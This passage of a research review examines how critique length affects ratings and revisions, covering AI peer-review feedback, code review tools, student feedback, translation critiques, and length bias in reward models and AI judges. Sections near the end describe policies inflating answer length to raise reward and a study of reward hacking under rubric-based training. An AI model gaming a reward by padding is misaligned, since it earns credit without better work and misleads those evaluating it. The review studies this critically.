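Thakkar and colleagues took their examples only from reviews that reviewers had revised after receiving three or four suggestions, following more than 60% of them. They chose this threshold because the average revised review incorporated about two-thirds of its suggestions. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a blog post for the conference, Zou and Thakkar write that AI feedback improved review quality in 89% of cases. That claim is too broad, because the 89% applies to revisions that followed most of the advice, and almost three-quarters of the reviewers who received feedback made no substantial change. Comparing final reviews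 drawn at random from the feedback and control groups would have measured the effect of offering feedback.

Evaluators who were not told which version was new could still see which was longer. Goldberg and colleagues warned about this kind of comparison in the 2023 version of their paper. They noted that in a study where authors rated reviews by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as more helpful than some human reviews, padding in the AI's reviews could produce a false positive result. Their later conference abstract extends the warning to evaluations of language models in peer review generally, and cites the ICLR study as an example. Thakkar and colleagues cite the padded-review trial as evidence that human evaluators are susceptible to length bias, and suggest that language models may be less biased. The 2023 paper by Goldberg and colleagues cites several studies in which AI judges also favoured longer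 text.

A rough calculation suggests that length alone is unlikely to explain a preference as strong as 89%. In the padded-review trial, 487 extra words gave the longer version a 64% chance of the higher score, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.58 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the gap is proportional to the number of added words, 80 extra words would produce a gap of 0.09, and the longer version would win about 52% of the time.

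This estimate could be far too low. Each NeurIPS evaluator saw only one version, so differences in their standards partly obscured the effect of padding. The two researchers in the ICLR study compared both versions of the same review, so even a slight preference for longer text, if consistent, could have led them to choose the longer version nearly every time. The reviews that followed most of their suggestions may also have grown by more than 80 words.

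Thakkar and colleagues' examples are better evidence that some revisions were real improvements. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", although the paper already reported results for one version of that model. After the feedback, the reviewer asked about a specific newer version and dataset. The new question is only a few words longer, and the paper's authors could answer it. Another reviewer had objected to an assumption in three theorems without explaining why. The revised comment is several times longer, but the reviewer used the space to cite two earlier papers that went beyond this assumption and to suggest what the authors could add.

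A third example is less convincing. The reviewer had complained that the paper did not cover visual tasks such as object detection. The system suggested two questions about how the method might extend to those tasks and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted them in after the original complaint. The questions make the comment longer and more polite, and they give the authors something to answer. But the reviewer does not say which extension matters or what answer would be satisfactory. A rater who valued specificity and one who just liked longer comments would probably both prefer the new version.

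To help separate these explanations, the researchers could also have padded each original review to the length of its revision and compared the two. A preference for the revision could not then have come from its length.

### Whether high ratings reflect the faults found

Ratings can still be useful despite length bias, because evaluators may respond to substance as well as padding. To measure how well ratings track substance, researchers need to know how many flaws reviewers could have found. Callaham and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews of manuscripts*, solved this by planting flaws in a fictitious manuscript.

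For three and a half years, the editors of a journal rated each review they received from 1 to 5. The data covered 4,161 reviews by 395 people. For the 124 who also reviewed the fictitious manuscript, Callaham and colleagues compared the number of flaws each person reported with the editors' average rating of that person's reviews. The correlation was 0.53, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

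A correlation of 0.53 means that differences in the average ratings account for about 28% of the variation in the number of flaws reported. Each average covers several reviews, and a single rating would be a much weaker guide, since only about 20% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between reviewers. The study therefore gives more support for using a series of ratings to identify good reviewers than for using one rating to judge one review.

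The result is compatible with length bias. People who report twice as many flaws probably write more, so editors who preferred longer reviews would also have rated them higher. The padded-review trial shows that ratings can rise when the number of flaws reported stays the same, while Callaham and colleagues show that higher-rated reviewers still tend to find more flaws in ordinary use. This relationship could weaken once reviewers, or AI critics, start writing to get higher ratings, because padding is much easier to produce than another correct criticism.

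### Automated scores for padded reviews

Goldberg and colleagues suggest automated evaluation as a possible remedy, but a program can reward length too. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) tests several automated measures of how well reviewers support their claims. An existing measure, SubstanScore, multiplies the share of claims that have evidence by the number of words in the review. If half of the claims have evidence, a 300-word review scores 150, and padding it to 600 words without changing that share would double its score.

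The measure that Mori and colleagues propose, WarrantScore, also considers whether the evidence justifies the claim. Suppose a reviewer rejects a paper because many others have studied the same topic. The argument depends on an unstated assumption, called a warrant, that conferences should not accept papers on well-studied topics. A language model writes out the warrant for each claim that has evidence, and another rates its plausibility on a four-point scale, which becomes a value *V* between 0.25 and 1. Claims without evidence count as zero. The average over all *N* claims is the warrant rate, and WarrantScore multiplies it by the word count:

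$$\text{WarrantScore}=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}V_n\right)\times\text{words}$$

Mori and colleagues took 1,000 reviews from ICLR 2019, had a language model summarise each one, and added the summary to the end of the review. This made the reviews about 70% longer. The table gives the mean scores before and after.

| Measure | Original | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 337 | 572 |
| SubstanScore | 163 | 285 |
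| WarrantScore | 105 | 175 |
| Share of claims with evidence | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Warrant rate | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Score from a model trained on human ratings | 1.68 | 1.05 |

SubstanScore rose by 75% and WarrantScore by 66%, almost entirely because both include the word count. The two measures that don't include it changed very little, by 0.07 standard deviations. Mori and colleagues conclude that these two are robust to padding because the changes were not statistically significant at the 1% level. A lack of significance alone would not prove that padding had no effect, but the small size of the changes also supports their conclusion.

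The model trained on human ratings gave the padded reviews lower scores, whereas human evaluators at NeurIPS gave padded reviews higher scores. The model might have learned to penalise repetition, but there is reason to doubt this, because it was trained on only about 350 reviews, and few of them can have ended with a machine-written summary. It also failed another test, in which Mori and colleagues compared 500 reviews that an AI judge had classed as adequate with 500 classed as deficient, and the model scored the deficient ones higher on average.

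Including word count in the WarrantScore formula makes the scores easy to inflate, but it also brings them closer to human ratings. On a set of 50 reviews that people had rated for how well the reviewers supported their claims, the correlation with the ratings was 0.69 for the warrant rate, 0.77 for word count alone and 0.82 for WarrantScore. On a second set of 509 reviews, rated for objectivity, word count alone had the highest correlation, at 0.33, compared with 0.27 for WarrantScore and 0.18 for the warrant rate. If human raters have a length bias, developers who choose a measure by its agreement with those raters will tend to choose one that gives longer reviews higher scores.

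The warrant rate was the only measure that both scored adequate reviews above deficient ones and stayed nearly the same after padding, but the difference between the two groups was small, with means of 0.28 and 0.23. It is also unclear how much the plausibility ratings contribute. When Mori and colleagues replaced these ratings with random numbers, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.69 to 0.68 on the smaller set, although it halved on the larger one. The warrant rate is an average, like the percentage of direct requests that Cabezas del Fierro and colleagues used, so a critic could raise it by leaving out faults that are hard to support.

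## Whether longer critiques lead to better revisions

A critique can get a high rating without improving the work. To find out whether length helps, researchers have to look at how the work changes after its author receives the critique. Few studies do this, and most of those that do only record the critiques' length without controlling it.

### Which AI code review comments developers act on

On GitHub, contributors propose code changes as pull requests, which other developers review before merging. AI tools can post review comments too. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,326 comments from 16 popular AI review tools. They counted a comment as addressed if a developer later made a change it had suggested.

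They could judge this for only part of the data. They kept English comments on merged pull requests, which left 4,486 comments from four tools, and added 1,166 comments by human reviewers on the same projects. They then compared the file each comment discussed with the version finally merged. If the file had not changed, they classed the comment as not addressed, which settled 65% of the cases. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked whether each comment was valid, meaning that it contained a specific suggestion a developer could act on. For valid comments on files that had changed, another model, o3-mini, judged whether the later changes carried out at least one such suggestion. On 150 hand-labelled comments, this procedure classified whether comments had been addressed with 91.5% accuracy.

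| Source of comments | Comments | Addressed, as a share of all comments | Addressed, as a share of valid comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| ai-pr-reviewer | 713 | 19.2% | 25.7% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| Human reviewers | 1,166 | 60.0% | 79% |

The range of 0.9% to 19.2% for AI and the 60% for people are shares of all comments, although Sun and colleagues describe them in their discussion as shares of valid comments. The last column, calculated from the study's own counts, excludes praise, summaries and vague advice, along with comments whose outcome was unclear. The gap between AI and human reviewers remains wide.

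Sun and colleagues also conclude that concise comments are more likely to lead to changes, but their evidence for this is weak. They trained a statistical model to predict from 36 features whether developers had addressed a valid comment, then used a technique called SHAP to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered each prediction. The correlation between a comment's length and length's effect on the prediction was −0.24, which is too weak by their own standard, since they say they focus on correlations stronger than 0.3. When they repeated the analysis with AI comments alone, length was not among the ten most important features.

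The combined data mix human comments, which developers usually acted on, with AI comments, which they usually ignored. If the human comments were also shorter, part of that difference could appear in the model as an effect of length. The definition of "addressed", in contrast, favors long comments, because a comment with ten suggestions counts as addressed if the developer adopts just one.

The share of code in a comment had a much clearer association with whether developers addressed it. They addressed 23% of valid AI comments that were more than about half code, but only 4% of those with no code. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers can easily copy and paste a ready-made solution. Adding code makes a comment longer, so advice to keep comments short could backfire if it led a tool to leave out the code.

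### Why an addressed comment need not be an improvement

One exchange in the study shows how a developer could follow a comment and make the code worse. A tool reviewing a test for a function that reduces the number of points in a data series suggested checking that the first and last timestamps stayed exactly the same. An experienced developer rejected this because rounding would make the check fail. After some discussion, the tool proposed a version that allowed a difference of 0.02 seconds, and the developer adopted it. If a less experienced developer had pasted in the original suggestion, the comment would have counted as addressed even though the new test would have been faulty.

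Developers with the least experience on a project addressed 16% of valid AI comments, while those with the most addressed 3%. Perhaps newcomers' code has more faults for the tools to find, but newcomers may also accept suggestions that an expert would reject. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture a change's size or value. It also can't show that the comment caused the change, since the developer might already have planned it or a human reviewer might also have asked for it.

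Some comments that developers did not act on may still have been useful. Sun and colleagues found 50 developer replies to such comments by AI tools. In 64% of the replies the developer defended the existing code, but in 14% they began a technical debate and in 10% they said they intended to make the change later.

### Critique length and the quality of revised web pages

Software can test some kinds of work directly, which measures quality better than checking whether the author followed the critique's advice. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, did this for interactive web pages. They trained one language model to write a page from a list of requirements, criticise it and revise it. As the critic, the model reads the requirements and the page's code, predicts whether the page meets each requirement, and explains how to repair the faults. Software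 then operates the page in a browser and scores it out of 100 for how well it works.

Meng and colleagues tried several ways of rewarding the critic. Under their main training objective, which rewards the critic partly for how much the revised page improves, the average score of the revised pages rose from 38.5 for the shortest critiques to 54.0 for the longest. Under the other objectives, the relationship between length and score was weaker or irregular. They call this analysis descriptive rather than causal because they neither controlled nor randomised critique length.

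The figures are also scores for the finished pages, so they don't measure how much the critiques improved them. Under the main objective, the average page score rose 2.4 points after revision, from 39.1 to 41.5. The gap in scores between pages with the shortest and longest critiques is 15.5 points, more than six times as large, so most of it probably comes from differences between the tasks or the first drafts. The longest critiques also seem to have been uncommon. If no length group averaged below 38.5, an overall average of 41.5 means that at most about a fifth of the pages had critiques in the longest group.

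The length of a critique also depends on how many requirements the task has, because the critic comments on them one by one. It will usually write more about a page with eight requirements than about a page with three, regardless of how good its advice is.

Comparing critiques of the same draft would remove these differences. Meng and colleagues already generate suitable data during training, when the critic writes three critiques of one draft and the model revises the draft three times in response to each critique. They could check whether the longest critique tends to produce the largest gain.

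### How the reviser affects a critique's usefulness

In the writing experiments by Kim and colleagues, using a larger reviser increased the gain from refinement by 0.31 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, while using a larger critic increased it by only 0.02 to 0.15. Since a critique's usefulness depends partly on the reviser, the best critique length may too.

One of their examples shows that a reviser can fail to carry out a more ambitious critique. The task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The critique from a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) listed separate changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the reviser made most of them. The critique from a model with 32 billion parameters proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending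 and dialogue, but the same reviser carried out only parts of it. An AI judge scored the larger model's critique higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33) but scored the reviser much lower for following it (3.50 against 8.75).

Kim and colleagues deliberately selected this example and three similar ones, and warn against concluding that smaller critics are generally better. Low scores for following a critique can also be misleading, because a reviser that makes five changes has followed all of a critique that asks for five but only half of one that asks for ten. Across 1,000 writing tasks, the reviser followed the larger critic's feedback less closely than the smaller critic's, but its average gain was slightly higher with the larger critic's feedback.

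Kim and colleagues also ran a control that bears more directly on length. They reused their trained critic's critiques from the main condition but gave the reviser ones written about other drafts. This kept the critiques' lengths and style the same overall. The table shows the average gain on a 100-point scale, from a starting score of 72.33.

| What the reviser received | Refinement gain |
|---|---|
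| No critique, only a request to improve the draft | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| The critique of this draft | 2.78 |

The critiques helped only when they were about the draft being revised. A long, detailed critique of something else was slightly worse than none. The table also shows that about a third of the gain from the matched critiques would probably have occurred without any critique, because the model could improve its work a little on a second attempt. Studies that only compare drafts with revisions also attribute this improvement to the critique.

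In a separate test, Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each to help a different model, and used their critiques to create training data for one of those models. That model's score rose with all three critics, but it rose most with the one trained to help it (3.63 points, compared with 2.75 and 2.29 for the other two).

### Student peer feedback

Education researchers have studied comment length in courses where students review each other's assignments. *What aspects of online peer feedback robustly predict growth* (Zong, Schunn and Wang, 2021) analysed 13 university courses with 2,421 students. All the courses used the same online system, which recorded how many comments each student gave and received, how many words the comments contained, and how helpful the recipients found them.

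For each course, Zong and colleagues fitted a regression that can be written in simplified form as

$$T_J=a+b\,T_{J-1}+c\,L_{J-1}+d\,N_{J-1}+e\,H_{J-1}+fJ+\varepsilon$$

where $T_J$ is a student's score on assignment *J* relative to the rest of the class, and $T_{J-1}$ is the score on the previous assignment. *L*, *N* and *H* stand for the total words, number of comments and average helpfulness in the previous round of reviewing. The full model has separate terms for the comments a student gave and those the student received. The coefficient *c* therefore describes whether students did better on the next assignment when the comments contained more words, if the number of comments and their rated helpfulness were the same.

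The number of words students wrote in comments and the number they received both predicted improvement, but the number of comments did not. Words written to others had the strongest association. Students who wrote one standard deviation more of them scored 0.147 standard deviations higher on the next assignment, about the difference between the 50th and 56th percentiles. Some of this may reflect diligence, because conscientious students write longer comments and also work harder on their assignments. But the association remained when Zong and colleagues controlled for the length of the comments students had written two assignments earlier.

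This study does not show that longer comments lead to better revisions, because the outcome it measures is the score on a new assignment. A student could learn from a comment without improving the original work, or fix every fault in it without learning anything. Zong and colleagues also use length as a stand-in for depth, because a long comment is more likely to locate a problem, explain it and suggest a solution. They quote a short comment that does none of these: "The topic is too simple, and not very attractive." Its recipient gave it the lowest rating for helpfulness and asked what it meant.

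Yang and Schunn (2026) later tried to separate depth from length in *Beyond small gains*. They compared six assignments in which students learned a lot from giving feedback with six in which they learned little. They controlled for length when selecting comments and coded each comment's focus and specificity. Specific comments about content were associated with larger benefits for the students who wrote them. This suggests that length is partly a proxy for specificity, although the study again measured what the critics learned, not whether anyone's revision improved.

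Zong and colleagues cite several studies in which students revised more after receiving elaborated feedback, or feedback with explanations and solutions. Wu and Schunn (2021) found in *The Effects of Providing and Receiving Peer Feedback on Writing Performance* that secondary school students who made more revisions went on to improve more as writers. Both results concern the number of revisions, and more revisions do not always make an essay better.

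In *Peer feedback content and sender's competence level in academic writing revision tasks*, Strijbos, Narciss and Dünnebier (2010) ran an experiment with 89 graduate students. Some received concise, general feedback and others received elaborated, specific feedback. The researchers attributed the feedback to either a highly competent peer or a less competent one. Students found elaborated feedback from a competent peer more adequate, but it also provoked more negative feelings. The groups with concise feedback performed better during the treatment, and students' perceptions of the feedback did not correlate with their performance.

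This experiment is a counterexample to the idea that feedback that seems better must be more effective. However, it had only about 18 students per group, and the two kinds of feedback differed in specificity as well as length, so it can't show which difference mattered.

### Adding points and adding detail

A critic can make a critique longer by raising more points or by saying more about each one, and these probably affect the revision differently. *RefineBench* (2025) tests how well language models improve their own answers, using checklists of what a good answer should contain. When an answer fails some items, the researchers can ask the model to revise it and list none, some or all of those items in the request. *RefineBench* reports that revisions were substantially better when the request listed more of the failed items, which the models would otherwise have had to find themselves.

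Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, tested the effect of additional detail when the main criticism stays the same. Seven language models translated sentences from parliamentary records, and a model scored and commented on each translation. Another model then rewrote the comments as a short version and a long version, both meant to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation. The long version also kept secondary details and qualifications and stayed close to the original length. The short version dropped them and was about 45% of the original length. The translating model revised the same first translation in response to each version.

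In one example, a German sentence said that heart disease kills more people than all other causes combined, but the translation said "more than any other single factor" and misplaced the word "almost" in a later phrase. The short comment gave the correct meaning of both phrases and asked for a revision. The long comment also described what the translation got right, quoted the German and explained why the translation deserved 75 out of 100.

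The short comments led to better revisions in all 42 combinations of translating model and language pair. On a 100-point automatic measure of translation quality, the revisions averaged 83.30 after short comments and 80.67 after long ones. Revisions made after short comments also did better on a second automatic measure, applied to 1,008 examples. Both measures use only the source sentence and the translation, so the length of a comment could not affect the score directly.

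The original translations averaged 83.46 over a larger set of examples, slightly higher than the revisions that followed short comments, so these figures do not show that short comments improved the translations. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to try again without feedback, the scores rose by 0.39 points. The short comments seem to have done less damage than the long ones, in a task where the first attempt was often good enough to leave alone.

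Rewriting the comments may have caused some of the damage. When the rewriting model made almost no changes to a comment, translations scored 1.87 points lower than with the original. In a smaller test with three translating models and two language pairs, translations averaged 81.9 with the original comments and 79.4 with the shortened ones. The main result is therefore better evidence against adding detail to a rewritten comment than for shortening an existing one. Liu and colleagues also had models write short or long comments from the start, which avoids rewriting. The short comments were still better by 1.15 points, although the models could have raised different issues under the two instructions.

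Length itself may not have been responsible. Among the short comments, and among the long ones, character count had almost no correlation with the quality of the revision. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra detail may direct the reviser's attention to too many targets, or that short comments may resemble the direct instructions used in training. They acknowledge that they would need short-form and detailed comments of equal length to distinguish these explanations. The rewriting was also imperfect. AI judges checked 84 rewritten comments of various kinds and found that 81 kept the original issue, but only 70 met a stricter standard for preserving the criticism.

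Goldberg and colleagues isolated the effect of padding on ratings, but no published experiment appears to have done the same for revisions. Such an experiment would need two critiques that make the same points with the same explanations, one of them padded, and a measure of quality that does not reward a revision for being longer. It would also need different kinds of revisers working from the same draft, since padding that has no effect on a large model might distract a smaller one or tire a person.

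## Tests for length preference in reward models and AI judges

Researchers have mostly tested reward models and AI judges for length preference on chatbot answers, so the results apply to critiques only by analogy. The results also vary greatly between models. The reward models of 2023 clearly favoured longer answers, but several recent ones penalise long answers, even correct ones.

### The 2023 findings

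The early studies are out of date because they used small models that newer ones have long surpassed. Shen and colleagues found a strong correlation between reward and length, but it did not show how much length mattered once a policy was trained on the reward.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this directly. They used three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions.
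- Stack contains pairs of technical answers from the Stack Exchange websites, ranked by upvotes.
- RLCD contains pairs of conversational replies, for which a language model had instructions to write one good reply and one bad one.

Researchers trained a reward model for each of three datasets, then trained a policy on that model's scores. The policy's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

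To separate the effect of length, they sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each bin:

$$\text{gain at equal length}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar R_b^{\,\text{after}}-\bar R_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if the lengths had stayed the same.

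| Dataset | Total gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is the least reliable of these shares, because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. WebGPT's share rose to 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow.

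Longer answers may have deserved their higher rewards, so Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on a reward that ignored content entirely:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

*L* is the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns a reward of 1, while answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. AI judges then compared each trained policy with its starting model. The policies trained only on length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Those trained on the learned reward models did about as well, winning 58%, 58% and 63%.

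The AI judges may have favoured length themselves, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but this can't fully explain the wins. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, answers on RLCD grew from 98 to 163 tokens, but their win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

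The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. A rule that always picks the longer answer would agree with 56% of the recorded choices on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Comparing answers to the same prompt rules out one explanation for the correlation, that some questions need longer answers.

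Singhal and colleagues traced this amplification by recording how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. It gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. In the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the longer answer was mostly the one labeled better. Its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly pairs where it preferred the longer answer but the shorter one was labeled better. A small number of easy examples seem to have taught the model to prefer longer answers, and it then applied that preference to pairs where the shorter answer was better.

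### How newer reward models score long correct answers

Developers have since curated their preference data to remove length bias. *One Bias After Another* tests whether they succeeded, using four recent reward models and an older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, that was trained without such curation.

The researchers had a small Llama model attempt a set of school mathematics questions 100 times each. For each question they kept one correct solution and one wrong solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to explain each step more fully while keeping the final answer, which raised the average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, without any correction for length.

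| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing when the correct and wrong solutions were of similar length. When the correct solution was verbose, it scored 83.7%, the highest of the five models. That score therefore reflects a preference for longer text, and the model would probably have favoured a wrong solution just as strongly if the researchers had expanded that one instead.

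The four recent models showed the opposite pattern. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise, and 44% of the time when it was verbose. This is overcorrection, in which an attempt to remove length bias has led models to prefer worse short texts to good long ones. The shorter solution was wrong, and rewriting the correct one had not changed its answer. A slight preference for brevity would do little harm if both solutions were correct.

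The test gives stronger evidence for the penalty than for its cause. The researchers attribute the penalty to efforts to remove length bias from the training data, which is plausible because the older model was trained without those efforts and shows no penalty. But the recent models differ from it in many other ways, and the researchers did not compare two versions of one model trained with and without the curated data. The rewriting may also have contributed, because the researchers checked the solutions before the Llama model expanded them, and any errors it made while adding explanations could have lowered the score.

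Reward models may also have learned to treat wordiness as a sign of inaccuracy. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that language models tended to write more when they were uncertain and that the wordier answers were often less accurate. If that is right, a penalty for length would help a reward model rank ordinary answers but would make it underrate a correct solution that someone had deliberately expanded.

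The same recent reward models still tend to give higher scores to longer responses. Across RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers many kinds of request, the rank correlation between reward and length was between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four recent models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool responses to different prompts, so they may partly reflect prompts for which long responses are better. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value on general requests and 0.08 on school mathematics.

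Those averages are far below the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, although the prompts and answers were different. A reward model whose scores correlate only weakly with length on ordinary answers may still favor or penalize a text that someone has made nearly three times as long. A policy's answers can also become much longer during training, so developers need to test reward models on expanded texts as well as ordinary ones.

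### Differences between AI judges

AI judges also vary in whether they prefer longer or shorter text. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges from four companies, all models from 2025 or earlier. It used 50 questions, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words) meant to add elaboration without new facts. The judges could choose either version or declare a tie. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter, so 1 would mean it always chose the longer text and −1 that it always chose the shorter.

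Soumik repeated the test with two prompts that were more elaborate. One asked the judge to reason step by step before choosing. The other also asked for marks on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and Soumik ran this second prompt twice, with the answers in opposite orders.

| Judge | Simple prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
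| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred longer text, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards shorter text. Claude's lean was a difference of only six pairs out of 50, which may well be chance. The gap between Claude and Llama is much larger, so there is stronger evidence that judges differ than that Claude prefers shorter text.

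In a second test, Soumik checked whether the judges could recognise when extra length was useful. He took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each to about 40% of its length. With the simple prompt, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude always chose it, even though it had slightly preferred the shorter text in the first test.

In 16 of the 50 pairs in the first test, the supposedly expanded version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored the judges by which text was longer, so choosing the original answer in these pairs counted as preferring length. The scores therefore measure a preference for longer text better than they measure a preference for padding.

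Prompting GPT-4o to reason carefully made it favour longer text, which matters for anyone who uses an AI judge to score critiques. Most of the change appeared with step-by-step reasoning alone, so the marks for completeness and depth can't be the main reason.

The most elaborate prompt also raised some judges' agreement with people's choices on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons between chatbot answers. Claude's agreement rose from 58% to 69.5%, Gemini Flash's from 63.5% to 71% and Llama's from 65% to 69.5%. All three judges' preferences also shifted towards longer text. These shifts are small for a test with 50 pairs, but they suggest that a developer who picks the prompt that best matches human choices could get a stronger length bias. Mori and colleagues' scores for peer reviews carried a similar risk, since including the word count improved the scores' agreement with human raters.

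Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of these judges. When two answers had the same content, four of the five strongly preferred the one with headings, bullet points and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Long critiques from AI models often have headings and lists, so a researcher who ignores formatting could mistake one preference for the other.

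Some AI judges have also favored length over correctness. Borisov and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and Lee (2024) with questions that contained their answers, so no calculation was necessary. Chatbots often added needless calculations and sometimes made mistakes in them. GPT-4, acting as the judge, tended to prefer the long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right.

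### Length as a carrier of information

All these tests assume that a good scorer should ignore length, but longer texts usually contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that this is the main reason AI judges prefer them. They divide the quality that a judge sees in a response *z* to an instruction *x* into two parts:

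$$Q(z\mid x)\;\propto\; D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x)$$

*D* is desirability, the probability that the judge would accept the response regardless of its length. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the response is to someone who knows the instruction. Longer responses had higher information mass, so in this account length raises the score indirectly.

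One test used GPT-4 both to write the responses and to judge them. GPT-4 compared each altered response with its ordinary response to the same instruction, so a 50% win rate would mean that the alteration made no difference.

Pasting each response three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Responses that GPT-4 had deliberately filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Responses prompted to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat responses limited to the most important points. Responses to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic won 70% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions.

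These results are good evidence that GPT-4 did not simply reward word count. But a response that appears three times in a row is obviously defective, and a judge that rejects it might still reward subtler padding, as human evaluators did at NeurIPS. In Soumik's test, Llama and Gemini often preferred the longer text even though the expansions were supposed to add no new facts, so the explanation may fit the GPT models better than other judges.

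The theory is also hard to refute, because one can attribute a long response's win to its information and its loss to low desirability, which is itself defined by whether the judge accepts the response. Entropy measures how much information a text contains, but not whether that information is true or useful. An invented statistic is hard to predict, so it could increase information mass as much as a real one.

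The theory doesn't easily explain the results for newer reward models. Extra explanation should add information to a correct mathematics solution without making it less correct, yet the four recent models scored the longer solution lower relative to the wrong solution.

As Hu and colleagues point out, a preference for longer responses is not necessarily a bias, since some of the added text may be useful. A win rate for longer texts can't distinguish useful content from padding, so researchers have to examine the added text itself.

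The reader's needs also matter. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the user asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of about 600 words over one of under 200, but people chose the shorter one. The long answer may well have contained more information about how to judge a tweet, but the user had only asked for a verdict.

Hu and colleagues propose comparing responses only with others of similar length. This stops a model from winning simply by writing more, but it also removes the credit a response might deserve for including more information, which Hu and colleagues themselves theorize is what judges reward.

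### Why checklists favour longer answers

A developer could try to reward useful information directly by listing what a good answer should contain. Many training methods now do this with rubrics, which are checklists written for each prompt. An AI judge marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item *k*, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

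Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubric-based reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical questions. During training, the model's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The reward came from a strong AI judge, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of individual checklist items before training.

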